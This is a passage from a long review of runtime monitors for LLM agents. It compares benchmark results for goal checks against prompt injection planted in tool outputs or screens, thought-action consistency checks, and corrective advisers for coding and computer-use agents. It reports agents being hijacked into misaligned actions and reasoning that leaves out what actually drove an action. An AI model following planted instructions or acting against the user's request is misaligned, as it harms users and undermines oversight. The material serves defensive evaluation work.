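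Ning and colleagues' own checker, DeAction, works with agents that operate a computer by clicking and typing. A quick check approves obviously relevant actions. For the rest, a model looks for malicious instructions on the screen, works out what the action would do, predicts its consequences and compares them with the task. DeAction replaces old screenshots with one-sentence summaries, which improved detection and cut the time per step from 18 to 11 seconds.

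### AlignmentCheck

The best-known goal check is AlignmentCheck, part of LlamaFirewall, Meta's open-source security system for agents. *LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) called the check "still experimental", although Meta was already using the wider system in production. According to *Cybersecurity for Agents*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, Llama 4 Maverick compares the user's request with the agent's reasoning, tool calls and output. If these drift from the request, LlamaFirewall stops the agent.

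Meta's *AlignmentCheck* documentation adds that the prompt contains a few worked examples, and that the model also looks for contradictions and compares planned actions with observed ones. AlignmentCheck is therefore partly a thought-action check, but the published scores don't show how much this part contributes.

Meta tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of assistant tasks such as banking and travel planning, with malicious instructions planted in the data that tools return. The Daily Pac's *Meta AI Open-Sources LlamaFirewall* (2025) gives these results:

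| Defence | Attacks that succeed |
|---|---|
| None | 17.6% |
| PromptGuard 2, a classifier that looks for malicious text | 7.5% |
| AlignmentCheck | 2.9% |
| Both | 1.75% |

With both defences, agents completed 42.7% of their tasks. The Daily Pac calls this a modest drop but doesn't give the completion rate without the defences, so their benefit is clearer than their effect on task completion. It says AlignmentCheck uses slightly more computation than PromptGuard, and that Meta plans to make checking faster.

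On a private Meta data set, AlignmentCheck caught 83% of attacks with a false-alarm rate of 2.5%. If both rates apply to whole runs and one run in 100 contains an attack, about one alarm in four would come from a real attack.

An outside test of LlamaFirewall was much less favourable. In *ADR*, Li, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own system at Uber. On AgentDojo, LlamaFirewall caught 37 of 38 attacks but also flagged 21 of 55 harmless tasks. On a benchmark of company tasks, it caught 8 of 42 attacks and flagged 40 of 260 harmless tasks, and it cost $0.46 and took 94 seconds per task. However, Li and colleagues describe LlamaFirewall as a smaller model, Llama Guard 3, combined with simple rules. That doesn't match Meta's description of AlignmentCheck, so these results may be weak evidence about AlignmentCheck.

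All three risks that Meta's documentation lists for AlignmentCheck involve malicious instructions, and AgentDojo tests the same threat. The scores therefore don't show whether AlignmentCheck would detect a mistake that an agent makes without being attacked.

### The same agent with and without a goal check

Two studies test the same agents with and without a goal check. They cover tool use on AgentDojo and computer use on RedTeamCUA, which contains planted instructions, and OSWorld, which contains ordinary tasks. Each cell gives the rate without the check, then with it.

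| Agent | Check | Attacks that succeed | Tasks completed under attack | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, tool use | Task Shield | 47.7% / 2.1% | 50.1% / 69.8% | 69.1% / 73.2% |
| GPT-4o mini, tool use | Task Shield | 27.2% / 2.2% | 49.9% / 54.5% | 68.0% / 68.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, computer use | DeAction | 60% / 6% | 44% / 76% | 42.9% / 40.7% |
| OpenAI CUA, computer use | DeAction | 42% / 4% | 82% / 84% | 26.0% / 30.7% |
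| OpenCUA-72B, computer use | DeAction | 32% / 2% | 48% / 60% | 39.0% / 39.6% |

The checks stopped most attacks, and all five agents completed more of the user's tasks under attack. An agent that follows a planted instruction may abandon the user's task, so blocking the instruction can help the agent finish that task as well as prevent harm.

On ordinary tasks, the effect is close to zero. GPT-4o completed four more of AgentDojo's 97 tasks, with one attempt at each, and that difference could easily be chance. These figures are also net changes, so we can't tell how many successes each check added and how many it removed.

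Jia and colleagues also tried repeating the user's request in the prompt, without checking any actions. On ordinary tasks with GPT-4o, this simpler defence did better than Task Shield. It raised completion to 84.5%, or 15 more tasks than with no defence, although 27.8% of attacks still succeeded. Task Shield's feedback also reminds the agent of the request, so some of its small gain may come from the reminder. Repeating the request didn't help GPT-4o mini, which completed two fewer tasks than with no defence.

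False blocks are common in some of these systems. Ning and colleagues built MisActBench, a set of 2,264 computer-use steps that people had labelled, 1,264 of them sound. They adapted Task Shield and another goal check, InferAct, to computer use and compared them with DeAction. With GPT-5.1 Instant as the checking model, the published precision and recall imply the following:

| Check | Misaligned steps caught | Sound steps wrongly flagged |
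|---|---|---|
| DeAction | 86% | 25% |
| Task Shield | 89% | 66% |
| InferAct | 87% | 65% |

These steps come from runs that contain attacks or inserted faults, so the false-alarm rates are probably lower in ordinary work. With GPT-5.1 Thinking as the checking model, DeAction wrongly flagged only about 7% of sound steps but caught fewer of the misaligned ones (77%).

A false alarm doesn't necessarily make the agent fail its task. With OpenCUA-72B on ordinary tasks, Task Shield and InferAct reduced the completion rate from 39.0% to about 36.5%, a much smaller loss than one might expect from their false-alarm rates. The agent had up to three chances to revise a flagged action, and there is often another acceptable way to proceed.

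Checking every action takes time, and DeAction accounted for 7.2 of the 28.1 seconds in an average step. It flagged 16% of steps across attacked and ordinary tasks, and in 78% of these cases the agent ended up with an action that DeAction accepted.

Nobody appears to have run comparable experiments with coding agents. A goal check might stop a coding agent from editing unrelated files, but there is little direct evidence on whether it would raise the resolve rate.

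### Goal checks on honest mistakes

*Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024) tests a goal check in a setting without attackers. Its method, InferAct, checks only actions with serious consequences, such as clicking "Buy Now". It uses one model call to guess the agent's task from its actions and their results, and another to compare this guess with the user's request.

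In one case, the user asked for blackout shades measuring 66 × 66 inches and the agent chose custom-sized ones. InferAct detected the difference, while the simpler methods in the comparison missed it. A purchase should satisfy the whole request, which is a stricter test than whether the action is a reasonable attempt.

When InferAct raised an alarm, a simulated user gave feedback and the agent tried again, for up to three rounds. The agent was GPT-4 Turbo:

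| Setup | Shopping | Question answering | Household tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 30.0% | 57.3% | 64.9% |
| InferAct, feedback only says right or wrong | 35.7% | 61.7% | 73.1% |
| InferAct, written feedback | 47.7% | 70.7% | 85.1% |
| User reviews every task, written feedback | 57.0% | 80.6% | 87.3% |

The gains are large, but the simulated user knew the correct answers. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the feedback by comparing the agent's choice with the correct one, such as the right product. The experiment therefore measures the combined effect of an alarm, expert help and another attempt. An agent working alone wouldn't have the expert help, which seems to account for much of the improvement in shopping.

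The comparison between detectors is more informative, because they all used the same kind of feedback and the simulated user could review at most half of the tasks. In shopping, the success rate was 47.7% with InferAct, compared with 37.3% when a model was asked directly whether the run was correct. A better detector can therefore make limited human review more effective.

InferAct still raised many false alarms. Fang and colleagues report effective reliability, which is the number of correct alarms minus the number of false ones, divided by all alarms. If this figure is E, then:

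precision = (1 + E) / 2

With GPT-4 Turbo as the checker, about 71% of the alarms were right for shopping (E = 0.42), 64% for question answering (E = 0.28) and 44% for household tasks (E = −0.12). Some false alarms occurred because GPT-4 Turbo added requirements that weren't in the task. For example, after an agent had correctly heated an apple and put it in the fridge, the checker raised an alarm on the grounds that the apple might have needed slicing first.

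MisActBench also includes misaligned actions that no attacker caused, and these were harder to detect than actions that followed malicious instructions. Ning and colleagues created many of them by choosing an unintended goal, such as deleting a file, and inserting the steps for it into a correct run. An incorrect rounding rule is even harder to notice because it fits the user's goal.

### How often do agents contradict their own reasoning?

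There is much less evidence for thought-action checks. No published trial appears to have compared the same agent with and without such a check, changing nothing else. Bouzenia and Pradel base their recommendation to add one on the weak association between misalignment and failure described earlier. *Agent-Editing World Model* (2026) uses the idea when preparing training data, rejecting examples in which the action follows a different strategy from the one proposed in the thought. This may improve the data, but it doesn't test the check as a monitor.

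Such a check may also find few contradictions. Wang (2026), in *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, had models play poker and write down a decision before acting. When a program read the decision from a labelled line, the action contradicted it 0.7% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4% for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

A cruder program, which searched the free text for phrases such as "should raise", reported mismatch rates of 26.4% for Haiku and 22.0% for Flash-Lite. It often mistook an option the model had mentioned and rejected for the model's decision. If the true rate is around 1%, nearly all of these reported mismatches are false, so agents should state their decisions in a fixed format for a thought-action check.

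Most of the poker errors occurred before the decision. In a separate run, Haiku also had to write down its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed to break even and the rule it was using. In one hand, it estimated a 42% chance of winning and needed 16.7%. Its rule was to raise if the difference exceeded five percentage points, but it broke that rule by deciding to call because its hand was "marginal", and then called as it had decided.

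Wang's program compared Haiku's decisions with a simple reference rule and could classify 653 of the errors:

- In 38%, Haiku's estimate of its chance of winning was badly off.
- In 33%, the estimate was reasonable but the decision broke the rule Haiku had just written.
- The other 29% were borderline cases.

A check that only compares decisions with actions would pass almost all of these. A program that applied Haiku's stated rule to its stated numbers could catch the 33%. It would miss the bad estimates, because applying the rule correctly to a wrong number can still produce a wrong action.

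Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically, without any monitor, reduced rule-breaking from 13.9% to 6.8% of decisions and raised its agreement with the reference rule from 60.6% to 68.8%. The reference is a rough formula, so closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean better poker. But the result suggests that operators should try clearer instructions before paying for a second model to check every action.

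*Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) finds a similar weakness in systems where one model plans and another acts. The two models often relied on different assumptions about the current state of the task, even when the actor followed the plan. In 49.4% of the planner-actor pairings, more than half of the failures involved this kind of disagreement with no detected departure from the plan. A check on whether the actor followed the plan would pass these failed runs. Giving the models reliable facts about the state reduced the disagreements and improved task success.

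### Does the written thought drive the action?

Checking an agent's actions against its stated reasoning is more useful if the reasoning influences what the agent does. Researchers can test this by changing the reasoning text and seeing whether the action changes.

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combines the prompt from one decision with the reasoning from another decision that led to a different action. When the model received about 90% of this reasoning, its most likely action matched the reasoning in 68.9% of 396 cases, compared with 98.5% of control cases, where the prompt and the reasoning favoured the same action. The written reasoning therefore strongly influenced the action but didn't fully determine it.

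*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) also finds that swapping an agent's reasoning changes which files it moves. In one test, the agent had to track whether a file was locked after its status changed. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 17 cases and the unlocked one in 4. With its own reasoning, it moved the locked file in 4 cases and the unlocked one in 37. In this test, the written reasoning seems to be part of how the model decides what to do. *ReflAct* (2025) reports a similar influence in a household task, where changing the thought made the correct next action more or less likely, depending on the thought's quality.

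The result doesn't hold for every kind of agent. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) tests DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot. When the researchers reversed the action choices stated in its reasoning, task success went from 86% to 91%, a difference that could be due to chance, and the robot's movements didn't shift in the intended direction. A thought-action check on this robot would compare its movements with text that had little effect on them.

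Even when the written reasoning influences the action, it can leave out other influences. Wang cites 2023 experiments in which misleading cues in a prompt swayed models' answers, but the models' explanations didn't mention the cues. So an action that passes a thought-action check fits the written reasoning, but that reasoning may omit some of what led to the action.

A goal check can work without reading the agent's reasoning. DeAction reads only the task, the actions and what appears on the screen, and it reduced successful attacks by at least 90% for all three agents. AlignmentCheck also reads the reasoning, which might give it earlier warning of a bad action or might cause it to misjudge the action. Running the same checker with and without the agent's reasoning would help show which effect is larger.

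## Correcting an agent while it works

A goal check mostly stops an agent from doing something the user didn't ask for. Some monitors also interrupt an agent that is doing the right task badly and try to correct it. TrajAD proposes a monitor of this kind but doesn't run it. Tests of such monitors have had conflicting results. In Vasudev and colleagues' trial, interruptions mostly made agents less successful, sometimes by 30 points or more, but several teams working on coding agents report gains of 5 to 25 points.

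### When an interruption pays off

Suppose an agent attempts a set of tasks alone, then attempts them again with a monitor. Vasudev and colleagues sort the tasks by the two outcomes:

| | Fails with monitor | Succeeds with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Fails alone | A | C (recovered) |
| Succeeds alone | B (disrupted) | D |

Let p be the share of all N tasks that the agent fails alone. The recovery rate r is the share of those failures that the monitor turns into successes, C / (A + C). The disruption rate d is the share of successes that it turns into failures, B / (B + D). The monitor adds C successes and removes B, so:

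change in success rate = (C − B) / N = p × r − (1 − p) × d

This is positive when p × r is larger than (1 − p) × d, which rearranges to:

p > d / (r + d)

If r and d are equal, the monitor helps only an agent that fails more than half the time. For an agent that succeeds on 80% of its tasks, r has to be more than four times d.

Vasudev and colleagues recommend estimating these rates in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before using a monitor. In their own pilot, Qwen-3-8B attempted 50 simulated household tasks from the ALFWorld benchmark and failed about 89% of them without the monitor. They measured r ≈ 12% and d ≈ 56%, which puts the threshold at 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56) ≈ 82%. The failure rate is above this, so the monitor should help, with an expected gain of 0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 ≈ 4.5 percentage points.

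The pilot's measured gain from undoing suspect actions was 4.7 points. The formula has to give the same answer, apart from rounding, because its rates came from the same runs, so the agreement isn't evidence for the formula. The full set of 202 tasks was a better test, and the same intervention raised the success rate there from 5.8% to 7.9% at best. That gain is in the same direction as the pilot's but about half the size. A disruption rate estimated from an agent that succeeds on about five tasks in 50 is bound to be rough.

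### A trial in which interruptions mostly did harm

For the trial, Vasudev and colleagues trained a very small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, as a critic that predicts from the log whether a run will fail. On steps from 21 tasks it hadn't seen in training, the critic had an AUROC of 0.94.

The critic interrupted when it estimated the chance of failure at above 60%, up to three times per run. In the rollback version, the scaffold undid the agent's last action and let it try again. In the warning version, the action stood, and the agent received a message with the critic's prediction of failure and an instruction to reconsider. Vasudev and colleagues tested four setups, using each version with and without a correction for overconfidence in the critic's probabilities.

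| Tasks | Agent | Success alone | Best setup | Worst setup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA (100 multi-step questions) | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 54.7% | 49.7% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 70.3% | 66.7% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 38.5% | 34.7% |
| GAIA (30 general assistant tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9% | 14.5% | 8.9% |
| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4% | 31.1% | 23.3% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7% | 16.7% | 12.2% |
| ALFWorld (202 household tasks) | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8% | 8.6% | 6.9% |
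| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7% | 15.8% | 13.4% |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1% | 16.6% | 15.3% |

The only clear gain is Qwen-3-8B's 2.8 points on household tasks (p = 0.014). Even this gain is uncertain, because it is the best of four setups and the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 4 points or more. MiniMax-M2.1's losses of 25 to 35 points on the other two benchmarks are far too large to be due to chance.

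The paper's main conclusion, that accurate failure prediction doesn't guarantee successful intervention, is true, but this critic was less discriminating in use than its AUROC suggests. In one pass through the HotPotQA questions, Qwen-3-8B answered 58 of 100 correctly by itself. When the critic was added, it interrupted 78 of the 100 runs at least three times, so at least 36 of those runs were on questions the agent had answered correctly alone. Some of these interruptions may have been justified, since an early interruption can derail a run that then needs correcting.

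Vasudev and colleagues also compared the critic with cruder policies, using rollback with Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA:

| When to interrupt | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Never | 57.0% |
| At random, on 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| At random, on 50% of steps | 41.7% |
| At random, as often as the critic would | 49.0% |
| When the critic predicts failure above 60% | 51.0% |
| When the critic predicts failure above 70% | 54.0% |
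| Only after step 5 | 53.0% |

At its usual threshold, the critic scored only two points higher than interrupting equally often at random. The same setup scored 54.7% in the main trial, so gaps of two or three points in this table mean little. But every policy did worse than leaving the agent alone, as did all six thresholds tested, from 40% to 90%.

A longer message didn't reliably help either. When the agent's own model wrote the feedback, Qwen-3-8B's success rate with warnings rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, still below its 57.0% without interruptions, while MiniMax-M2.1's success rate fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. The published template for this feedback contains an instruction to stop, the predicted chance of failure and a request to think more carefully, but nothing about what might be wrong.

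On HotPotQA, all the disruptions happened on questions that the agent would have answered correctly at step 0 or 1 without interruption. For a question about a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, the agent immediately gave the right answer, "Gweilo". After three interruptions, it returned Chinese characters instead of the English spelling, which counted as wrong. In another case, the agent had the answer at once, but interruptions sent it searching until it ran out of steps without answering. MiniMax-M2.1 often failed this way. The share of its runs that ended with no answer rose from 3.3% to 46.1%, which accounts for much of the collapse in its performance.

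Vasudev and colleagues estimate that forbidding interruptions during the first two steps recovers 2 to 3 points. On the household tasks, however, interrupting only later in the run removed the benefit of interrupting entirely. Success was 5.8% with warnings and 4.3% with rollback, compared with 5.8% for the agent alone.

### Some recoveries are luck

An agent's result can change between two attempts at the same task, so some apparent recoveries would have happened without the monitor. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports that two identical runs of GPT-4o mini, with the randomness setting at zero, differed on about 15% of labels.

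Figures from Vasudev and colleagues show how large this effect can be. Always picking the better of two plain Qwen-3-8B runs on HotPotQA would raise the success rate from 57% to 68%. The second run must therefore succeed where the first failed on about 11% of tasks, and the reverse should be about equally common. A second plain run would then appear to have a recovery rate of 11/43 ≈ 26% and a disruption rate of 11/57 ≈ 19%. With these rates, the formula gives a threshold of 43%, which equals the agent's own failure rate, as it should for a monitor that does nothing.

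With the critic, the pass described above turned 7 of 42 failures into successes (17%) and disrupted 11 of 58 successes (19%). An ordinary rerun without the critic could have produced just as many disruptions. The net change in success is more reliable than either rate, because lucky gains and unlucky losses cancel out on average. Anyone running a pilot should run the plain agent twice and use the second run as the comparison.

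### Advice from a stronger model

The trials on coding agents differ from this one in who gives the advice. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues (2026), in *Online Monitoring and Corrective Steering of Programming Agents*, built a monitor called LivePlan that separates spotting trouble from giving advice. Fixed rules do the spotting:

- Some problems make LivePlan block the agent's next action, such as editing before finding the bug, submitting without validating the patch, or going round in a loop.
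- For milder ones, such as a long stretch of steps in the same phase of work or a repeated action, LivePlan lets the action go ahead and adds advice.

A stronger model then reads the bug report and the recent steps, and recommends what to do next. LivePlan calls this model at most once every five steps and uses a prewritten message between calls. LivePlan can block an agent up to five times in a row before it has to let the action through.

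An older approach is to consult the adviser at regular intervals. SWE-PRM, a 2025 system for coding agents, does this every five steps, and Meta's Wink also checks periodically. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues had no runnable code for either system, so they built a periodic adviser modelled on both. They also tested LivePlan's rules with only prewritten messages. The baseline was the coding agent SWE-agent working alone, on 264 Python tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.2-Codex advised the first two models in the table, and MiniMax-M3 advised the third. Each cell gives the resolve rate and the average cost per task.

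| Agent's model | Alone | Rules, prewritten messages | Adviser every five steps | LivePlan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.8%, $0.05 | 25.0%, $0.11 | 28.8%, $0.12 | 34.1%, $0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.2%, $0.78 | 18.9%, $0.98 | 26.1%, $0.84 | 28.4%, $1.04 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 52.5%, $0.24 | 54.2%, $0.23 | 54.5%, $0.32 | 58.0%, $0.24 |

LivePlan gained 5 to 15 percentage points, including 5 to 11 points on SWE-bench Verified. The periodic adviser gained 2 to 13 points on SWE-Bench Pro. This result is indirect evidence about SWE-PRM, because the original SWE-PRM system may use better prompts.

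In this experiment, the content of the message seems to matter more than its timing. Replacing the prewritten messages with the stronger model's advice, while keeping the same rules, adds 9.1, 9.5 and 3.8 points for the three agents. Replacing the five-step schedule with the rules, while keeping the adviser, adds 5.3, 2.3 and 3.4 points. The second comparison doesn't isolate timing, because LivePlan can block actions.

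LivePlan's rules led to advice from the stronger model in 83% to 94% of all runs, so they do little to identify the bad ones. They mainly determine when in a run the agent gets help. In one case from the periodic version, the adviser told an agent to keep exploring just after it had opened the faulty code. The adviser suggested a patch five steps later, but the agent had already decided to finish.

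Across the three agents, the periodic adviser recovered 99 tasks and disrupted 44, while LivePlan recovered 92 and disrupted 11. By this count, LivePlan did better only because it disrupted fewer tasks. But LivePlan disrupted only two of the tasks that DeepSeek-V3 solved alone, and chance alone should have caused more losses than that, because DeepSeek-V3's results on 42 of the 264 tasks changed between repeated runs with no monitor. LivePlan's true disruption rate is therefore unclear.

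Advice from a strong model can also do harm. Liu, Dehghan and colleagues tested SAGE, a method in which GPT-5.2-Codex or MiniMax-M3 reads a finished run and writes a new plan, and the agent then starts again. Two of the three agents did worse with SAGE than alone. In one run, the plan called for editing a file that didn't exist. The agent spent its first 10 steps looking for the file and ended without a patch, though it had solved the same task by itself.

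### Cadence

The largest reported gain comes from *Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026), in which a strong model, GPT-5.2 in the main test, periodically inspects the run and writes guidance each time. If the agent is roughly on track, its next action goes ahead and the guidance applies to later steps. If it is stuck or about to make things worse, Cadence discards the action and makes the agent choose again. The first inspection is at step 5. The gap between inspections grows by 2 steps each time the agent is on track, up to 20 steps, and returns to 5 when Cadence discards an action.

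The paper gives the improvement as 25.33%, which is in percentage points. On 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a simple coding agent running Gemini 2.5 Flash went from 17.00% to 42.33%, or from 51 tasks to 127. In relative terms, that is an increase of 149%. The gains were smaller for models that solved more tasks alone:

| Agent's model | Alone | With Cadence | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 17.00% | 42.33% | +25.33 points |
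| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 37.67% | 52.67% | +15.00 points |
| GPT-5-mini | 48.33% | 53.00% | +4.67 points |

With Gemini 2.5 Flash, average token use per task, including the monitor's, fell from 1.42 million to 1.03 million because runs became shorter. In a second scaffold, Moatless, token use rose from 0.32 million to 0.48 million, while the resolve rate rose from 24.00% to 39.67%. These totals count tokens from GPT-5.2 and the agent's model equally, so they don't show how the cost changed.

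Cadence's changing inspection schedule mainly saves money. When Wang and colleagues replaced it with an inspection every three steps and kept the rest of the system, the resolve rate was 45.67%, slightly higher than with the full system, though the difference could be due to chance. Letting the monitor discard actions seems to matter more. With inspections every five steps, the resolve rate was 34.00% when the monitor could only add advice and 42.00% when it could also discard actions.

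Before building Cadence, Wang and colleagues ran a pilot that allows a rough estimate of r and d. They split the 300 tasks into 155 that GPT-5-mini had failed alone and 145 that it had solved, then ran all of them with a basic monitor that gave advice at fixed intervals. With advice every three steps, the agent solved 23.87% of the first group and at least 88.28% of the second. So r is about 24% and d is at most 12%:

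- threshold: 0.117 / (0.239 + 0.117) ≈ 33%, compared with a failure rate of 52%
- gain: at least 0.517 × 0.239 − 0.483 × 0.117 ≈ 6.7 points

This basic monitor therefore did at least as well with GPT-5-mini as the finished Cadence, which gained 4.67 points, but the basic monitor used about a quarter more tokens.

Part of that 24% is luck. If 15% of results change on a rerun, as they did for GPT-4o mini, about 22 of the 155 failures (14%) would become successes without any help. The basic monitor achieved the same rate, 14.19%, with advice every 15 steps. GPT-5-mini finishes in about 23 steps, so at that interval it would usually get advice only once. Advice every three steps probably turned some failures into successes, but perhaps one in ten rather than one in four.

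Cadence's monitor also does some of the agent's work. In one Django task, the agent had to make deleting a record clear its identifier. Django has a standard deletion path and a fast path, and the agent had changed the standard one. Cadence rejected the submission and told the agent to edit the fast path, which was the solution. Wang and colleagues judged that an intervention was essential in 112 of Cadence's 246 successes, and 72% of those interventions corrected reasoning errors like this one.

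An operator might therefore do better by giving the whole task to the stronger model. The Cadence and LivePlan studies don't include the adviser working alone as a baseline, so they don't show whether a weak agent with a strong adviser is good value.

### Fixed rules for stalled runs

A program that spots repetition and sends a prewritten message costs almost nothing to run, but there is much less evidence that it helps. In LivePlan, rules that sent prewritten messages improved results by 1.7 to 5.8 points. Wang and colleagues tested the same idea and found gains of 7.0 points in one scaffold and 1.7 in the other.

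Lewis (2026) tested a detector of this kind as part of a package in *Same Model, Different Harness*. The detector fires when, for example, the agent repeats a failing command or keeps rereading material without editing anything. The scaffold then prompts the agent to change its approach. The package also shortens old tool results as the model's context window fills up and fixes a few predictable problems with commands. The baseline scaffold keeps every result in full and ends the run when the window is full.

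With a small window of 20,480 tokens, the package raised the number of solved tasks from 43 to 72 out of 169, a gain of 17 percentage points. With a window of 262,144 tokens, the agent solved 102 tasks without the package and 101 with it. The detector doesn't depend on window size, so most of the gain with the small window probably comes from shortening old results, which lets the agent keep working. The interval for the large window runs from 5.9 points worse to 4.7 points better, so the detector could still have a modest effect. With the small window, the package used 80.7 million prompt tokens and the baseline used 37.8 million, largely because runs with the package lasted longer. Lewis recommends a trial that switches only the detector's messages on and off.

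*TokenEconomizer* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to such a trial, with much stronger agents. Its guard looks for repeated errors or an unusually long run, then asks a language model whether the agent is stuck. The first time the agent is stuck, the guard sends it a message suggesting a different approach. If the agent gets stuck again, the guard ends the run. Over three passes through 277 tasks, the guard had no clear effect on Claude Code's success rate, which went from 74.7% to 76.2% with Sonnet 5 and from 74.0% to 72.6% with Opus 4.8. Costs fell by 7% and 5%, respectively.

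Li, Xu and colleagues also show why repeated errors alone are a poor trigger for an alarm. Of 60 earlier runs, 45 hit the same error more than once, and 36 of those 45 succeeded. An alarm on every repeated error would have flagged those 45 runs, of which 20% failed, compared with 17% of all runs.

Rules also miss failures that involve no repetition. When Wang and colleagues ran LivePlan on SWE-bench Lite, 152 tasks failed, and its rules never fired in 35 of them. The agents had chosen the wrong code to change, written a faulty fix or fixed only part of the problem.

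### Breaking loops by choosing another action

A warning can fail to break a loop even when the detector is right. In *CANDID*, Lee and Choi (2026) studied computer-use agents whose models were small enough to run locally. When they warned one of these agents that it was looping, it repeated exactly the same action 61.5% of the time.

The CANDID system uses a simple rule to flag possible loops and asks the agent's own model to confirm them. It then samples four candidate actions, removes any that would continue the loop, and has the model pick from the rest. For example, an agent that kept pressing Ctrl+V with an empty clipboard could also propose typing the web address directly. When the agent proposes stopping, CANDID samples four more actions and accepts "done" only if they all agree.

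Lee and Choi ran three models on 361 tasks from OSWorld, five times each. CANDID raised success by 2.0 to 4.5 points. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-30B with a 50-step limit:

| Method | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Agent alone | 35.3% |
| Written warning about loops | 37.0% |
| Written objection when the agent stops too early | 34.2% |
| Both written messages | 35.8% |
| CANDID | 38.8% |
| Sampling several actions at every step | 23.5% |

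CANDID used 19% more prompt tokens and took 10% longer. The last row shows that the same basic technique does serious harm when a scaffold applies it all the time.

The check on stopping works by making the agent less likely to stop, and it doesn't judge completion well. With another model, OpenCUA-7B, and a 100-step limit, it reduced false claims of success from about 241 to 172 per pass, but runs that hit the step limit rose from 19 to 65. The overall success rate still improved from 26.1% to 30.6%.

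### Why the results disagree

The baseline failure rate predicts the effect of an intervention less well than one might expect from the formula. Qwen-3-8B failed 81% of the GAIA tasks alone, and every setup in Vasudev and colleagues' trial made it worse. MiniMax-M2.5 failed only 26% of SWE-bench Verified, yet LivePlan improved it by 5 points. A high failure rate leaves more runs to rescue, but this helps only if the intervention can rescue them.

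The advice itself seems to be a larger part of the explanation. The small critic told agents that they might be failing, which gave them a reason to doubt good answers without helping them fix bad ones, whereas GPT-5.2 could tell an agent which piece of code to change. LivePlan's results support this, because the stronger model's advice added more than the choice of trigger did. The choice of monitor also made a difference with Cadence, where Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 25.3 points with GPT-5.2 as its monitor, 20.3 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 16.3 with DeepSeek V4 Pro.

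Timing probably explains much of the harm in question answering. Many of those runs were already correct at the first step, and the agents had only 15 steps to recover from an interruption. Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged 53 steps on its coding tasks, with a limit of 150, and Cadence didn't inspect anything before step 5. Wang and colleagues examined 284 of Cadence's failures and attributed only 8% to late inspections. In 50%, the monitor misdiagnosed the problem or gave poor guidance, and in 39% the agent didn't fully carry out good guidance.

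These explanations are hard to separate because the studies differ in all these ways at once. The most useful missing experiment would be to give the HotPotQA agents advice from a much stronger model, or to give coding agents the small critic's generic warning, and change nothing else.

If the adviser's strength is the main factor, the large gains won't carry over to an operator who already uses the best available model, because there is no stronger model to ask. Cadence's gains shrink to under 5 points for GPT-5-mini, and the guard tested by Li, Xu and colleagues had no clear effect on Sonnet 5 or Opus 4.8. CANDID shows that an agent can improve without a stronger adviser, but the gains were only a few points, and the models were small ones that often get stuck in loops.

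### Choosing between finished runs

An operator can also run the agent twice without interrupting it and keep the better result. Vasudev and colleagues estimated the most that interrupting and choosing could each achieve on HotPotQA. They assumed a critic that intervenes only in runs that would fail, and a judge that always picks the better run.

| Agent | Alone | Perfect critic, with rollback | Perfect choice between two runs |
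|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0% | 64.7% | 68.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3% | 75.0% | 77.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0% | 68.0% | 75.0% |

With a perfect critic, interrupting a run to redirect it gains 4 to 8 points, while choosing between runs gains 7 to 11. False alarms can't explain the difference, because a perfect critic never disrupts a good run. For these agents, starting again fixes more failures than redirecting a run that has gone wrong.

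Real judges fall well short of this. Two Qwen-3-8B runs disagree on about 22% of the questions. A judge that picks the right run in a share q of those cases gains 22 × (q − 0.5) points, which is 11 points for a perfect judge and 3.3 for one that is right 65% of the time. When Vasudev and colleagues used their critic as the judge, it picked the right run in 7 of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 for Qwen-3-8B. These are far too few cases to show whether the critic does better than chance.

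However, a poor judge does little damage. A judge that chooses at random leaves the success rate unchanged, whereas random interruptions lowered Qwen-3-8B's success rate by 8 to 15 points.

Choosing between two runs requires completing both, and it works only if the agent's actions can be kept separate or undone, which is possible with a patch but not with a sent email. It also doesn't help if both runs fail because the agent doesn't understand the bug, whereas a stronger adviser might supply the missing idea. The baselines for LivePlan and Cadence don't include a choice between two unassisted runs, so it isn't clear whether choosing or advising would be the better use of the same money on coding tasks.

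## Self-critique without outside feedback

An operator without a stronger model can still have the agent's model review its own work. In pure self-critique, the model gets no test results, tool output or other outside evidence between drafts, so it has to find its mistakes using the same knowledge it had when it made them.

### How the loop works

Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Refine*, gave the loop its best-known form, in which a single model does everything:

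1. Produce: the model answers the task.
2. Criticise: it rereads the task and its answer, then writes feedback that identifies a specific fault and suggests a fix.
3. Stop or revise: if the feedback shows that the answer is good enough, or the loop has reached its limit of four rounds, the loop ends. Otherwise the model writes a new answer, with its earlier answers and feedback in the prompt, and goes back to step 2.

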